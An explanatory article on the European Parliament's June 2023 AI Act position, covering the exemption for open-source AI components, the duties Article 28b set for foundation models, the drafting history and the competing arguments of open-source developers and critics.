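# The European Parliament's 2023 position on open-source AI in the AI Act

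## What the Parliament adopted in June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. On 14 June 2023, when the law was still a draft, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on it. The Parliament exempted AI components from the law if they came with a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the material. An AI component is a part used to build an AI system, such as software, data or a model. The exemption had several exceptions, and the broadest concerned foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. The Parliament wrote new duties for anyone offering such a model, and these applied even if the model had an open licence. The Parliament's position never became law, and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has its own wording on both points.

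The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national government ministers, then each adopt a negotiating position setting out the changes they want. Their negotiators meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues, and the law passes only if the Parliament and the Council approve the same text.

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. In the Parliament, two committees shared the work, each with a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats, was rapporteur for the Internal Market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, for the Civil Liberties committee. They presented a first draft in April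 2022, and the committees agreed on their text on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament voted on 14 June, with 499 members for, 28 against and 93 abstaining. The file then went back to committee for the negotiations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's official summary of the vote.

The Parliament introduced the open-source exemption. The Official Journal printed the adopted text in January 2024 as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a list that runs to Amendment 771, with the Commission's wording in one column and the Parliament's in the other. The Commission's column is blank beside the exemption. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), a policy group's analysis of the committees' text, found no provision on open-source development in the Council's version either. The Council's version has no exemption, but it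 does explicitly include open-source systems. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a general purpose AI system counts as one however its provider supplies it, "including as open source software".

### The exemption and its exceptions

Amendment 164 added the exemption to the article on the law's scope, as Article 2(5e). Under it, the Act does not apply to AI components under free and open-source licences, "except to the extent" that a provider places them on the market or puts them into service as part of a high-risk AI system or one that falls under Title II or Title IV. The second sentence reads, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3."

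Several of these words are terms of EU product law. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means supplying a product in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

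High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's main requirements, including risk management throughout the system's life and a conformity assessment. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the draft, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, pointed out that the Parliament added a condition that systems in this second group must also pose a "significant risk" of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

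Title II of the Parliament's version banned practices including social scoring, real-time biometric identification in public places, predictive policing based on profiling, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Title IV required that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, and that anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake label it.

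A summary that lists only high-risk systems as exceptions makes the exemption sound wider than it was, because Title IV also applies to ordinary systems that interact with people. Much of what developers build from open components interacts with people without being high-risk. Some accounts published at the time were even less precise. The European Parliament's summary listed an exemption for open-source components without stating any limits, and the lawyers' network GALA (2023) called the development of such components "largely exempt".

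Open Future drew the opposite conclusion from the same clause and doubted that the exemption covered anything beyond components "that are not functional in themselves". That goes a bit far. A small open-source model that detects broken biscuits on a production line would have stayed exempt, even though it works on its own, because it doesn't interact with people and has no use on the high-risk list. But the group was right that the exemption covered little finished AI, since it excluded foundation models and everything that interacts with people.

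The words "to the extent" tie the loss of the exemption to a particular product, so the same code can be covered by the law when used in a company's system and exempt when offered on its own download page.

Developers could also rely on Article 2(5d), whatever their licence. It exempted research, testing and development from the law until the system reached the market, provided the work respected fundamental rights and other EU law. Testing in real-world conditions was not exempt.

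### What the recitals added

The Parliament added three recitals to accompany the exemption (Amendments 32 to 34). A recital is a numbered paragraph that comes before the articles of an EU law and explains them. It helps courts and authorities interpret the articles but is not legally binding.

Recital 12a restates the exemption and its high-risk, Title II and Title IV exceptions, and gives an economic case for the exemption. The European Parliament never defined "AI component", but the recital refers to "software and data, including models" under open licences, which suggests that a model could be a component. The recital does not mention the exclusion of foundation models, which is in Article 2(5e).

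Recital 12b is about repositories and money. Neither developing a component collaboratively nor making it available on an open repository, meaning a public download site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, should count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. Since those two events are the usual triggers for duties under the Act, this is a substantial protection for people who simply upload their work. The Parliament then described what might turn such work into a commercial activity:

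- charging a price for the component, except in transactions between micro enterprises;
- charging for technical support;
- providing a software platform through which the provider makes money from other services;
- using personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The recital uses the word "might", so none of these signs is conclusive. It also does not mention donations, sponsorship, or programmers whose employers pay them to work on an open project, all of which are common in open-source development.

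Under recital 12c, the Act should not oblige open-source developers to meet the requirements it places on suppliers along the AI value chain, in particular towards a provider who has used their component. The Parliament wanted developers to be encouraged, but not required, to adopt common documentation practices "such as model and data cards", which are short standard descriptions of what a model or dataset contains and its limits.

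### Foundation models and the duties of Article 28b

Under Amendment 168, a model is a foundation model if its developer trained it "on broad data at scale" and meant its output to be general, and if people can adapt it to many different kinds of task. All three features are matters of degree, and the definition sets no minimum number of parameters or amount of computing power. A separate entry defines "large training runs" as those above "a very high threshold", but it gives no figure. Recital 60g excludes pre-trained models that are made for a narrower set of applications and cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

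Article 28b, which came in with Amendment 399, contains the duties. The provider has to meet them before making the model available on the market or putting it into service. They hold whether the model stands alone or sits inside a product, whether customers reach it as a service, and also if it is "provided under free and open source licences". The second paragraph lists seven duties:

- (a) Risk mitigation. Through design, testing and analysis, the provider must show that it has identified and reduced the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This work runs from before development to its end, with methods such as the involvement of independent experts. The provider must also document the risks that it could not remove.
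- (b) Data governance. The provider may use only datasets that have gone through appropriate checks, in particular on whether the sources are suitable and whether the data contain biases.
- (c) Performance and safety testing. The model must reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand its behaviour), corrigibility (how far they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and keep them throughout its life. The provider has to assess this with methods such as evaluations that involve independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing.
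- (d) Energy. The provider must apply standards for cutting energy use, resource use and waste, though only once such standards exist. The model must also make it possible to measure and log the energy and resources that it consumes.
- (e) Documentation. The provider must write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream providers, the companies that build systems on the model, can meet their own obligations.
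- (f) Quality management. The provider must set up a system that ensures and documents compliance with the article. The Parliament left room to experiment with how.
- (g) Registration. The provider must enter the model in an EU database. The entry covers the data sources, the model's capabilities and limitations, the risks that remain and why, the computing power and training time, benchmark results and the outcome of internal and external tests.

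The provider also has to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market or goes into service. This is routine for a company, but a loose group of volunteers may not exist for that long.

Three more duties apply if the model is used in generative AI, which the article describes as systems specifically intended to generate content such as complex text, images, audio or video. The provider must comply with the Title IV rule that people should know they are dealing with an AI system. It must train the model, and where applicable design it, with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, without prejudice to freedom of expression. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of copyrighted training data. These duties also apply to anyone who specialises an existing foundation model into a generative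 system, so they would have covered a start-up that adapted another developer's open model.

The maximum fine for a breach was €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that was higher, compared with €40 million or 7% for the banned practices. In recital 60g, the European Parliament stated that these obligations did not make foundation models high-risk systems. It justified the separate rules mainly on the ground that downstream providers lacked control over how others had developed the model.

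### Three cases

Suppose a volunteer writes a code library that pulls job titles, dates and qualifications out of documents, using a small model that can do nothing else. The volunteer puts the library on GitHub under an open licence, free of charge. The model is too narrow to be a foundation model, so the library is an AI component within Article 2(5e), and under recital 12b the upload does not count as placing it on the market. The volunteer has no duties under the Act, though a model card would be welcome. If the volunteer later sells technical support, that might count as a commercial activity, but on the wording of Article 2(5e) the exemption still holds. It ends only if the library is placed on the market as part of a high-risk, Title II or Title IV system.

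An open-source library can lose its exemption when a company builds it into a tool that screens CVs and sells the tool to employers. Annex III lists systems for screening or filtering job applications, so if the tool poses a significant risk to applicants' rights, it is high-risk and the library inside it loses its exemption. The company is the provider and is responsible for risk management, technical documentation, the conformity assessment and registration. Its duties extend to the library because recital 6b treats a larger system that would not function without its AI component as a single AI system. A company that sees no significant risk may send the national authority a reasoned notification, and the authority then has three months to object. If the company has misclassified the tool and sells it before the three months end, it faces a fine.

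The volunteer's copy on GitHub stays exempt. It is a little less clear whether the volunteer owes the company any help. Recital 12c, the volunteer's best argument, suggests not, but recitals are not binding. Article 28(2a) calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies components for it, setting out the information and assistance the supplier must give. It makes no exception for open-source suppliers.

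The third case is a research lab that trains a language model on text from across the web and publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, on Hugging Face under an open licence. The model is a foundation model because its training data are broad, its output is general, and others can adapt it to many tasks. The last sentence of Article 2(5e) removes the exemption, and Article 28b applies, with its seven duties and ten years of record keeping. The three generative duties also apply if the model is used in systems that write text, as language models usually are. The lab has these duties even if it is small and earns nothing from the release, unless recital 12b's protection for repositories also covers foundation models, which the text leaves unclear.

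Openness would have eased one of the lab's duties. Under recital 60f, a provider that offers a foundation model as a paid or free online service should cooperate with downstream providers for as long as the service runs. The provider can end that commitment by handing over the model along with extensive information about the datasets and the development process, which a well-documented open release more or less does. However, if the CV-screening company replaced the volunteer's library with the lab's model, Article 28(2) would oblige the lab to supply technical documentation and any other information, technical access or assistance the company needed to comply. The volunteer could point to recital 12c, but the lab's obligation is in the article itself, which names providers of foundation models.

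## Why components were exempted and foundation models were not

The Parliament wanted to encourage people to share AI components, and it thought legal duties should fall on the company that turns a component into a regulated product. It treated foundation models differently because companies can build a huge number of products on a single model but have little control over how its developer made it. Both arguments are in the recitals, but the recitals give no separate reason for applying the rules to foundation models with open licences, so any explanation of that choice is partly inference.

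### The case for exempting components

The European Parliament made its economic argument in recital 12a, citing Commission research that free and open-source software can contribute between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's GDP. The figure covers open-source software in general and isn't broken down for AI, so the Parliament was assuming that open AI components would bring similar benefits. It particularly wanted to help small firms, start-ups, academic researchers and individuals. They can least afford lawyers and compliance staff, and many would presumably stop publishing their work if sharing it for free made them legally responsible for what others did with it.

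The Commission had built its draft around the uses of AI, but the author of a component often doesn't know how others will use it. A volunteer's library could help a historian index old letters or an employer reject applicants. A company that sells a screening tool built with the library chose that purpose, can test the tool on real applications and earns money from it, so it is much better placed to deal with the risk. Applicants remain protected because the company's duties extend to the library.

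The company does have to understand code it did not write. An open licence helps because the company can read, test and change the code. The Parliament hoped that model and data cards would supply some of the missing information.

### The case for regulating foundation models

Open Future pointed out that the Parliament had departed from the Commission's method by regulating the technology itself as well as its uses. If the Parliament had regulated only uses, it would have left foundation models alone until someone built them into a regulated product. It gave its reasons for also regulating the technology in recitals 60e to 60h (Amendments 99 to 102).

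Recital 60e focuses on the reuse of foundation models. Developers design these models for general and versatile output, and often train them on large amounts of data from many sources. The models can then do tasks they weren't specifically trained for, and each one "can be reused in countless downstream AI or general purpose AI systems". The Parliament did not spell it out, but this fairly clearly implies that a fault in the model can appear in every product that uses it, and that checking the model once takes less work than having every downstream company look for the same fault.

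Those companies may also need help while they use a model as an online service, so recital 60f calls on the provider to cooperate with them. The provider could end this cooperation by handing over the model, or by restricting the service so that the companies could comply with the law without help.

In recital 60g, the European Parliament linked the downstream provider's lack of control to a "power imbalance". It added that foundation models are complex, can have unexpected effects and have a very uncertain future. It wanted the developer to take a fair share of the responsibility, which meant doing some of the work before anyone downstream had chosen a use. Foundation models' lack of a particular purpose also helps to explain why the Parliament did not class them as high-risk, since that label mostly depends on what a system is for.

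The same recital leaves out narrower pre-trained models, on the ground that they are easier to interpret and therefore less unpredictable. This reason is weak, because a narrow model can be a neural network just as opaque as a large one, and the Parliament itself wrote in recital 6a that many AI systems rely on mathematical relationships that people find difficult to understand. A better reason is that a narrow model can go wrong in fewer ways. A developer can use a good sample of documents to test a model that only extracts dates and job titles, but no sample comes close to covering what people might ask a general language model.

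In Recital 60h, the Parliament accepted that expertise in conformity assessment of foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. It relied instead on methods that developers were already working on, such as model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unintended outputs. Because the field was changing fast, it also wanted the Commission and a new AI Office to review the rules for foundation models periodically.

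According to recital 60h, these internal assessments should apply regardless of a model's distribution channel, its development method or the kind of data it handles. This is the closest the four recitals come to discussing open source. Article 28b lists free and open-source licences among the distribution channels, so the Parliament apparently saw an open licence as one more way to deliver a model, with no bearing on whether the model needed testing. This reasoning concerns how widely the tests should apply, but doesn't explain why a non-profit lab that gives its model away should have to carry them out.

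### Which reasons hold for open models

The power imbalance is much smaller with an open model. When a company uses a model through a paid online service, it can't inspect the weights, and the provider can change the model, raise the price or cut off access. A company that has downloaded an open model can inspect the weights, adapt them and keep the same version for as long as it likes. The Parliament partly recognised this in recital 60f, which made handing over the model one way for a provider to end its duty to cooperate. Weights alone would not have ended that duty, because they reveal little about the training data, and a small firm may lack the staff or computing power to do much with them.

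The argument from reuse applies at least as strongly to open models. Anyone can copy an open model, adapt it and pass it on, so its faults may spread further, and the developer can't recall the copies. This is a good reason to test models before release, as Article 28b required. Open models are also no easier to predict, although more people can study them and report what they find.

Openness does least to address flaws that enter a model during training. *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) makes this argument most fully. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote it in response to a proposal by Germany, France and Italy to exempt foundation models from regulation altogether. The institute argued that decisions about data and design affect a model's safety for as long as people use it. In its view, nobody can ensure cybersecurity, interpretability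 and predictability by working on the finished product alone, and biased training data will make outputs more discriminatory "irrespective of what product developers do".

That claim about bias is too strong. Product developers can train a model further on better examples or filter its output, and they have more ways to do this when the model is open. But leaving the problem to them is wasteful. Suppose the training text of the research lab's language model mostly describes engineers as men. A company that uses the model to screen CVs might notice that it ranks women lower for engineering jobs, and could correct for that in its own tool. A bank that uses the same model to assess loan applications would have to find out for itself how the bias affected its customers. Neither can examine the training data unless the lab has published it, whereas the lab can examine the data before anyone copies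 the model.

However, the Future of Life Institute was writing about providers who supply models "for commercial benefit" and did not discuss free releases. Its argument is good support for checking the data and testing the model before release, but much weaker support for requiring a lab with no income to run a quality management system and keep records for ten years. In *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to the Parliament's negotiators, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, accepted that only the original developers can properly address some risks and asked for proportionate duties for open-source developers.

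The institute also rejected model cards as a substitute for testing, because they rely on the developer's own assessment. The Parliament took a similar view for foundation models, although it accepted model cards for ordinary open components.

The Parliament's economic case for openness applies to foundation models too, since an open foundation model may be the most valuable component a start-up can download. Excluding these models from the exemption therefore had a drawback by the Parliament's own reasoning, which the Parliament did not weigh in the recitals. It may have had two sensible reasons for the exclusion that do not appear in the text. It may have thought that an open licence changes who can use and study a model but does not fix its flaws. It may also have worried that a large company could escape the duties simply by publishing its weights.

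### How the exclusion entered the text

The exemption seems to have come first. Jordan Maris, a former Parliament staff member who later joined the Open Source Initiative, said in a conference talk, *Why Europe needs the OSAID* (Maris, 2025), that a young policy adviser asked "what about open source?" when the negotiations were nearly over. In a comment on the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris claimed responsibility for creating the exemption and added that nobody at the time knew what open-source AI meant. The talk places the adviser's question before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which doesn't fit well with the negotiations being nearly over, since the political groups were still negotiating the following April.

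On 14 March 2023, the rapporteurs presented their proposal for general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) quotes their definition, which is almost word for word the one Parliament adopted for foundation models in June. The proposal would have required external audits of a model's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. The June text instead required the model to be assessed with methods such as evaluations involving independent experts. Parliament may have made this change because auditing methods were lacking, as recital 60h describes.

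By 23 March, nine days after the rapporteurs' proposal, Article 2(5e) of the draft denied the open-source exemption to "fundamental general purpose AI models". Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, a letter to four members from GitHub, Hugging Face and six other organisations, reproduces the open-source provisions from that draft. The signatories wanted the exclusion removed and said that earlier drafts had been more generous. The timing suggests that the negotiators added the exclusion to stop the exemption from cancelling the new duties for open models.

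Most of the March wording survived until June, but open-source developers lost a binding protection. In the March draft, a sentence in Article 28(2) exempted developers of open components from having to assist a provider who integrated their component into a high-risk system. That sentence is in neither Article 28(2) nor Article 28(2a) of the text that the European Parliament adopted. The idea survives only in recital 12c, which was already in the March draft and cannot override an article. Parliament even took the opposite approach in recital 60, where it asked third parties in the value chain to share information with providers and mentioned free and open-source licences as one way they distribute their work. It is unclear why the negotiators dropped the sentence from Article 28(2).

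They also dropped the closest thing to a definition of an AI component, a recital in the March draft that grouped open "software, models and data" under that term. The recital would have made it clearer that a small model could qualify as a component.

The negotiators explained their thinking on foundation models in April, in the open letter *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Tudorache, Benifei and ten other members from five political groups signed it. They described the AI Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses, argued that powerful systems which people can easily adapt to many purposes needed additional rules, and promised a set "specifically tailored to foundation models". They were responding in part to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and shared some of its concerns but rejected its "more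 alarmist statements".

The members' letter does not mention open source. It is about "very powerful" AI, whereas the definition the Parliament adopted has no threshold for power and could cover much weaker models. Many of the open models the Parliament brought under Article 28b were probably not what the signatories had in mind.

The terms were still changing that month. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that on 20 April a revised text separated foundation models from general-purpose AI, and that the committees had to postpone a vote planned for 26 April because work on this part of the law was unfinished. The groups reached a deal on 27 April. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, they confirmed the stricter duties for foundation models and agreed not to table alternative amendments. The only partial exception was the centre-right European People's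 Party, which might still try to change the rules on biometric identification.

The deal left little room to reopen the open-source provisions. The committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The open-source provisions Open Future described that day were the same in substance as those in the plenary text. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the groups were divided over remote biometric identification when the full Parliament debated the law on 13 June.

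Both rapporteurs linked the new duties to the arrival of products like ChatGPT. In an S&D Group statement issued as the trilogues began, Benifei called ChatGPT "a wake-up call" about the risks of AI (*Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*). Tudorache told Fleming-Jones in October 2023 that the Parliament had added the duties because these models became significant only after the Commission made its proposal in 2021 (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*).

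Tudorache could not imagine the provision disappearing, but he expected the negotiators to narrow it. He acknowledged that the term "foundation model" had come to include smaller models and said the negotiators were looking for technical criteria to decide which models the law should cover. A threshold based on a model's power would probably have exempted many small open-source developers from the duties, whatever licence they used.

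## Objections from open-source developers and from critics of any exemption

By October 2023, when Tudorache talked about narrowing the foundation model duties, open-source developers had been asking for something similar for six months. They believed that the Parliament had written Article 28b with large companies in mind, and that volunteers and small labs could not comply with it. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, by contrast thought the Parliament had been too quick to exempt open-source components at all.

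### The case against the foundation model duties

Several organisations that joined Open Future in its letter of 14 April 2023 about the March draft had a direct interest in the rules. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, and Hugging Face need people to keep uploading code, data and models. EleutherAI and LAION, non-profits that build open models and datasets, would have had to carry out the duties themselves.

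The signatories accepted that high-risk and commercially deployed systems should meet the law's requirements. They wanted the Parliament to delete the sentence that denied the exemption to general-purpose models. Their main example was EleutherAI, which had released 16 language models for research, along with 154 saved versions of each from different stages of training. Researchers can use these versions to study, for instance, how bias in the training data affects a model's output. If every version needed its own entry in the EU database, EleutherAI would have to make 2,464 entries.

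That number comes from the strictest reading of the June text, which kept the registration duty but did not specify whether saved versions of one model needed separate entries. An authority could reasonably have accepted 16 entries, or perhaps one for the whole series, since EleutherAI trained all the models on the same data. Even 16 entries would have been real work for a non-profit that gives its models away.

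The signatories also feared that EleutherAI would have to spend time on conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. The June text did not require this for foundation models, but it did require testing, technical documentation and a quality management system, so developers would still have had to do much of the work.

While the Parliament was still drafting, LAION made a broader case in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. It objected to "one size fits all" rules that treated a closed service like ChatGPT the same as a model that anyone can download and inspect. It argued that such rules would leave European researchers and businesses dependent on a handful of foreign firms. Most of the letter's supporters were academics, but they also included a German association of more than 400 AI companies and Robin Rombach, who co-developed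 the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION also asked the EU to build public supercomputing facilities where researchers could study large open models and test the riskiest ones under strict security.

LAION's main fear was that the law would treat every foundation model as high-risk. The Parliament rejected this in recital 60g and excluded narrow, specialised models from the definition, which met part of LAION's request. But the definition still covered small models with general abilities. A student's language model would have had the same seven duties as OpenAI's, so the complaint that the rules were one-size-fits-all was largely fair.

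In its analysis of 11 May, Open Future complained that the duties were vague as well as broad. It counted six uses of "appropriate" in Article 28b. All six were still there in June, two in each of the duties on risk, data and testing. Vague wording can help a small developer, because a modest set of tests might be appropriate for a modest model, but the developer can't be sure of that in advance, and a wrong guess would do much less harm to a large company. Open Future feared that the article would create "regulatory moats around large tech companies".

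To address the vagueness, the Parliament wanted technical standards to accompany the duties, and it asked the Commission to request the first ones within two months of the law's entry into force. Standards would have made it clearer what developers had to do, but would not have covered the cost of compliance.

In July 2023, six of the eight April signatories set out the practical problems in a joint paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They estimated that several hundred open models already met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model. They called the quality management system the biggest obstacle for volunteers. Such a system normally requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and a typical volunteer project has neither. They also asked who would keep records for ten years when a project has no formal organisation. EleutherAI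 was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. These are strong objections, and the Parliament's only concession was to let providers experiment with how they managed quality.

The developers' worries about outside experts and energy depend on a stricter reading of Article 28b than its wording requires. They feared they would have to hire independent auditors, but the article mentions independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. They also pointed out that open projects usually train models on someone else's computers, so only the owner can measure the energy used. The article requires developers to design models so that their energy use can be measured. This is an odd requirement for a model, which is a file of numbers, but it doesn't oblige the developer to take the measurements.

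The joint paper's signatories also objected that the research exemption in Article 2(5d) did not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face hosted 50,000 public demos, which let people without technical skills try a model and find its faults. As Open Future acknowledged in May, the limit responded to civil society groups' worry that companies would run pilot projects on real people without the law's safeguards. The signatories accepted that the Parliament wanted to prevent a loophole and asked only for limited testing. A demo in which visitors type questions out of curiosity is very different from a pilot that sorts benefit claims, and the Parliament could have written a rule that allowed the first but not the second.

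### What the developers wanted instead

Few of these critics wanted to exempt open foundation models from every obligation. The April letter came closest, and the small deletion it proposed would have had a large effect. The signatories assumed that commercially deployed models would still face the law's requirements, but Article 2(5e), as they quoted it, contained no general exception for commercial use. A large company could have published a powerful model, earned money from services around it, and stayed exempt until someone built the model into a high-risk, Title II or Title IV system.

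Open Future had signed that letter, but four weeks later it argued that the rules should cover open models. It proposed baseline duties for all foundation models, whatever their licence, and further duties for models that providers deployed at scale or offered commercially. It thought excluding high-risk, Title II and Title IV systems from the open-source exemption was useful because this stopped people from using open source as a loophole. Article 28b required a summary only of the copyrighted material used to train generative models, but Open Future wanted transparency about all training data in every type of AI system.

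In the joint paper, the signatories asked the negotiators to define AI components, confirm that collaborative development and uploading to a public repository triggered no duties, support the planned AI Office, allow limited real-world testing, and set proportionate duties for foundation models. Those duties would follow the same two-tier idea, with a baseline of risk mitigation, data governance and documentation, plus the three generative duties. The rest of Article 28b, including performance and safety testing, energy, quality management and registration, would apply only to models that were on the market commercially or above a threshold set by the AI Office.

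It makes sense to leave quality management out of the baseline, since it is the requirement that is hardest on volunteers and does least for safety. Moving performance and safety testing out is harder to defend, because a fault the developer misses can spread with every copy. The change would have reduced testing less than it seems, though, because the duty to mitigate risks also involves testing.

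The baseline would have applied only to models on the market or in service, and the signatories also wanted the law to confirm that uploading a model to a repository counted as neither placing it on the market nor putting it into service. Together, these requests might have left a lab that only uploaded its model with no duties, which is less than Open Future had proposed in May.

On the day of the Parliament's vote, Creative Commons warned in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* that the duty to guard against unlawful content might push developers towards copyright filters that also blocked lawful uses. The Parliament had tried to limit that danger by protecting freedom of expression in the sentence that imposed the duty. A month later, Creative Commons still signed a paper that accepted the duty as part of the baseline.

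Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, earns money from models and had the most to gain commercially from lighter rules. Its paper *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* proposed amendments that would have limited Article 28b to models intended for high-risk systems, and required high-risk systems to use only models that complied with it. Other models on the market would have had to follow the general principles in Article 4a, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, on a "best efforts" basis. Anyone sharing a model freely outside commercial activity would have had no duties. The company rightly noted that people who adapt existing models may never see the original training data, so they can't check it for bias.

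Stability AI's proposals went further than its description of them as "modest" suggests. The proposed limit on Article 28b would also have applied to closed models. A company could have sold a general chatbot model without the seven duties as long as it did not intend the model for high-risk uses. Image generation is not on the high-risk list either, so Stability AI's own best-known product would probably have been exempt. To prevent abuse, the company proposed that authorities judge a developer's intentions from its statements, contracts and financial interests.

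Mozilla was wary of making commercial intent the test. Anyone can use an openly released model for almost any purpose, and companies such as Meta and Stability AI had released some of the most popular ones, sometimes with the aim of commercialising them. Mozilla also wondered whether a programmer who received some pay for maintaining a component alongside a day job would count as a commercial actor. It asked for criteria that included revenue, a case-by-case process for difficult projects, and duties in proportion to what open-source communities could manage. It reasoned that downstream companies can do more of the testing themselves when the weights are open, and more of the data checks when the training data are open. That is a fair basis for lighter duties, but a case-by-case process, like the word "appropriate", would leave a volunteer not knowing the answer before publishing.

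*Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (Law and Krier, 2023) argued that restrictions on open models should depend on how dangerous the models are. It proposed leaving the open models of the time unrestricted, starting to build the capacity to test for dangerous abilities, and restricting the release only of future models that were demonstrably more complex, capable and dangerous, such as those that posed biosecurity or cybersecurity risks. Law and Krier both worked at Google DeepMind, which competes with open-model developers, but their proposal did not simply favour their employer. It would have freed existing open rivals from most of the rules while making it possible to restrict stronger ones later.

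This proposal might have suited EleutherAI best. It would have done less about the ordinary faults that also worried the Parliament, because a model does not need to be especially capable to discriminate against job applicants. However, Law and Krier suggested that transparency and documentation requirements could apply to all foundation models, which would at least have helped downstream companies look for such faults.

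### The case against the exemption

ALLAI objected to the other half of the Parliament's compromise, the exemption for components. In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Muller and Rebrean complained that nobody had defined what the Parliament was exempting. "Open source" covers many different licences, and the Open Source Initiative had only begun in June 2023 to work out what the term should mean for AI. A "component" might be code, a dataset, a model or a training process. They warned that without definitions, people could claim the exemption for things that did not deserve it.

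The developers largely agreed. The joint paper first asked for a definition of components, and Mozilla wanted the law to accept only licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's existing definition, which rules out restrictions on use. The Parliament had already partly addressed licences in recital 12a by listing what they allow people to do. It did not similarly explain what components are, but Recital 103 of the final Act later described them.

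A strict definition of open source could have denied the exemption to developers who tried to prevent abuse while granting it to those who allowed every use. Muller and Rebrean pointed to the Hippocratic License, which lets people use software only if they respect human rights, as a response to the harm that open technology can do. Mozilla's test would exclude that licence because it restricts use. Mozilla proposed that lawmakers name any such licences they also wanted to exempt.

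Muller and Rebrean also worried about the effects of exempt components inside regulated products. They gave the example of an open dataset that represents some groups of people badly. Nobody would have to check the dataset before publication, and a company could then use it to build a high-risk system that discriminates.

The joint paper describes a real case of this kind, though its signatories used it to defend openness. Lensa, an app that turns people's photos into glamorous portraits, produced sexualised images of women. It ran on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained on LAION's open dataset. Because the dataset was public, a reporter could search it and find specific images that encouraged the behaviour, which would have been nearly impossible with a closed dataset. But the reporter found them only after the app had reached the public, and ALLAI wanted to avoid discovering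 problems only after release.

The Parliament answered that the provider of a high-risk system would have to deal with such a bias before selling the system. Lensa was an entertainment app with no obvious high-risk use, so that duty would not have applied to it.

ALLAI's best argument is economic. A company that wants to use an exempt component in a high-risk system has to bring it up to the law's standard, and Muller and Rebrean thought this might take so much effort that companies would avoid open components. The exemption would then harm the developers it was supposed to help. This seems most likely for datasets, because a company often can't reconstruct how someone else collected and labelled the data. The argument is less convincing for code, which the company can read and test.

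Besides encouraging model and data cards, the European Parliament offered one remedy that the critics did not discuss. Under recital 62, suppliers of AI components could choose to undergo an outside conformity assessment to increase trust in their work. A well-funded project might have done so to attract business users, but an unpaid developer would be unlikely to pay for an assessment of something they gave away. Ending the exemption would not have solved the problem either, since companies would probably have had fewer components to choose from.

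Muller and Rebrean recommended that, at the very least, open components should not be exempt from the ban on certain AI practices. Article 2(5e) had already dealt with most of this by lifting the exemption for components of systems banned under Title II, a limit they mentioned at the start of their article. The remaining gap concerned developers who only publish a component. If someone uploads code for collecting faces from social media and a company builds it into a banned facial recognition database, the company breaks the law, but the developer probably doesn't.

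Their other minimum request was to consider applying the general principles in Article 4a to open components. Stability AI had suggested the same principles as the lighter alternative to Article 28b for many open models, so the exemption's critics and a company that wanted fewer duties both suggested using the same provision. It would have achieved little for either of them, because Article 4a requires only best efforts and the Parliament specified that ordinary AI systems could apply the principles through existing provisions "without creating new obligations".

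Muller and Rebrean had a stronger case in asking for a way to intervene when an exempt component becomes too dangerous, which Article 2(5e) did not provide. In the paragraph just before Article 2(5e), the Parliament had given the Commission a power to prevent abuse of the research exemption, and it could have done the same for open-source components.

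## The points in dispute and how the final law settled them

The negotiators argued over foundation models until almost the end of the trilogues. By mid-November 2023 Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed light duties for every foundation model and heavier ones for models used at scale, much as the open-source developers had suggested in July. Spain also wanted the Commission alone to enforce some of these duties, with the power to demand access to a model, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). France, Germany and Italy then opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

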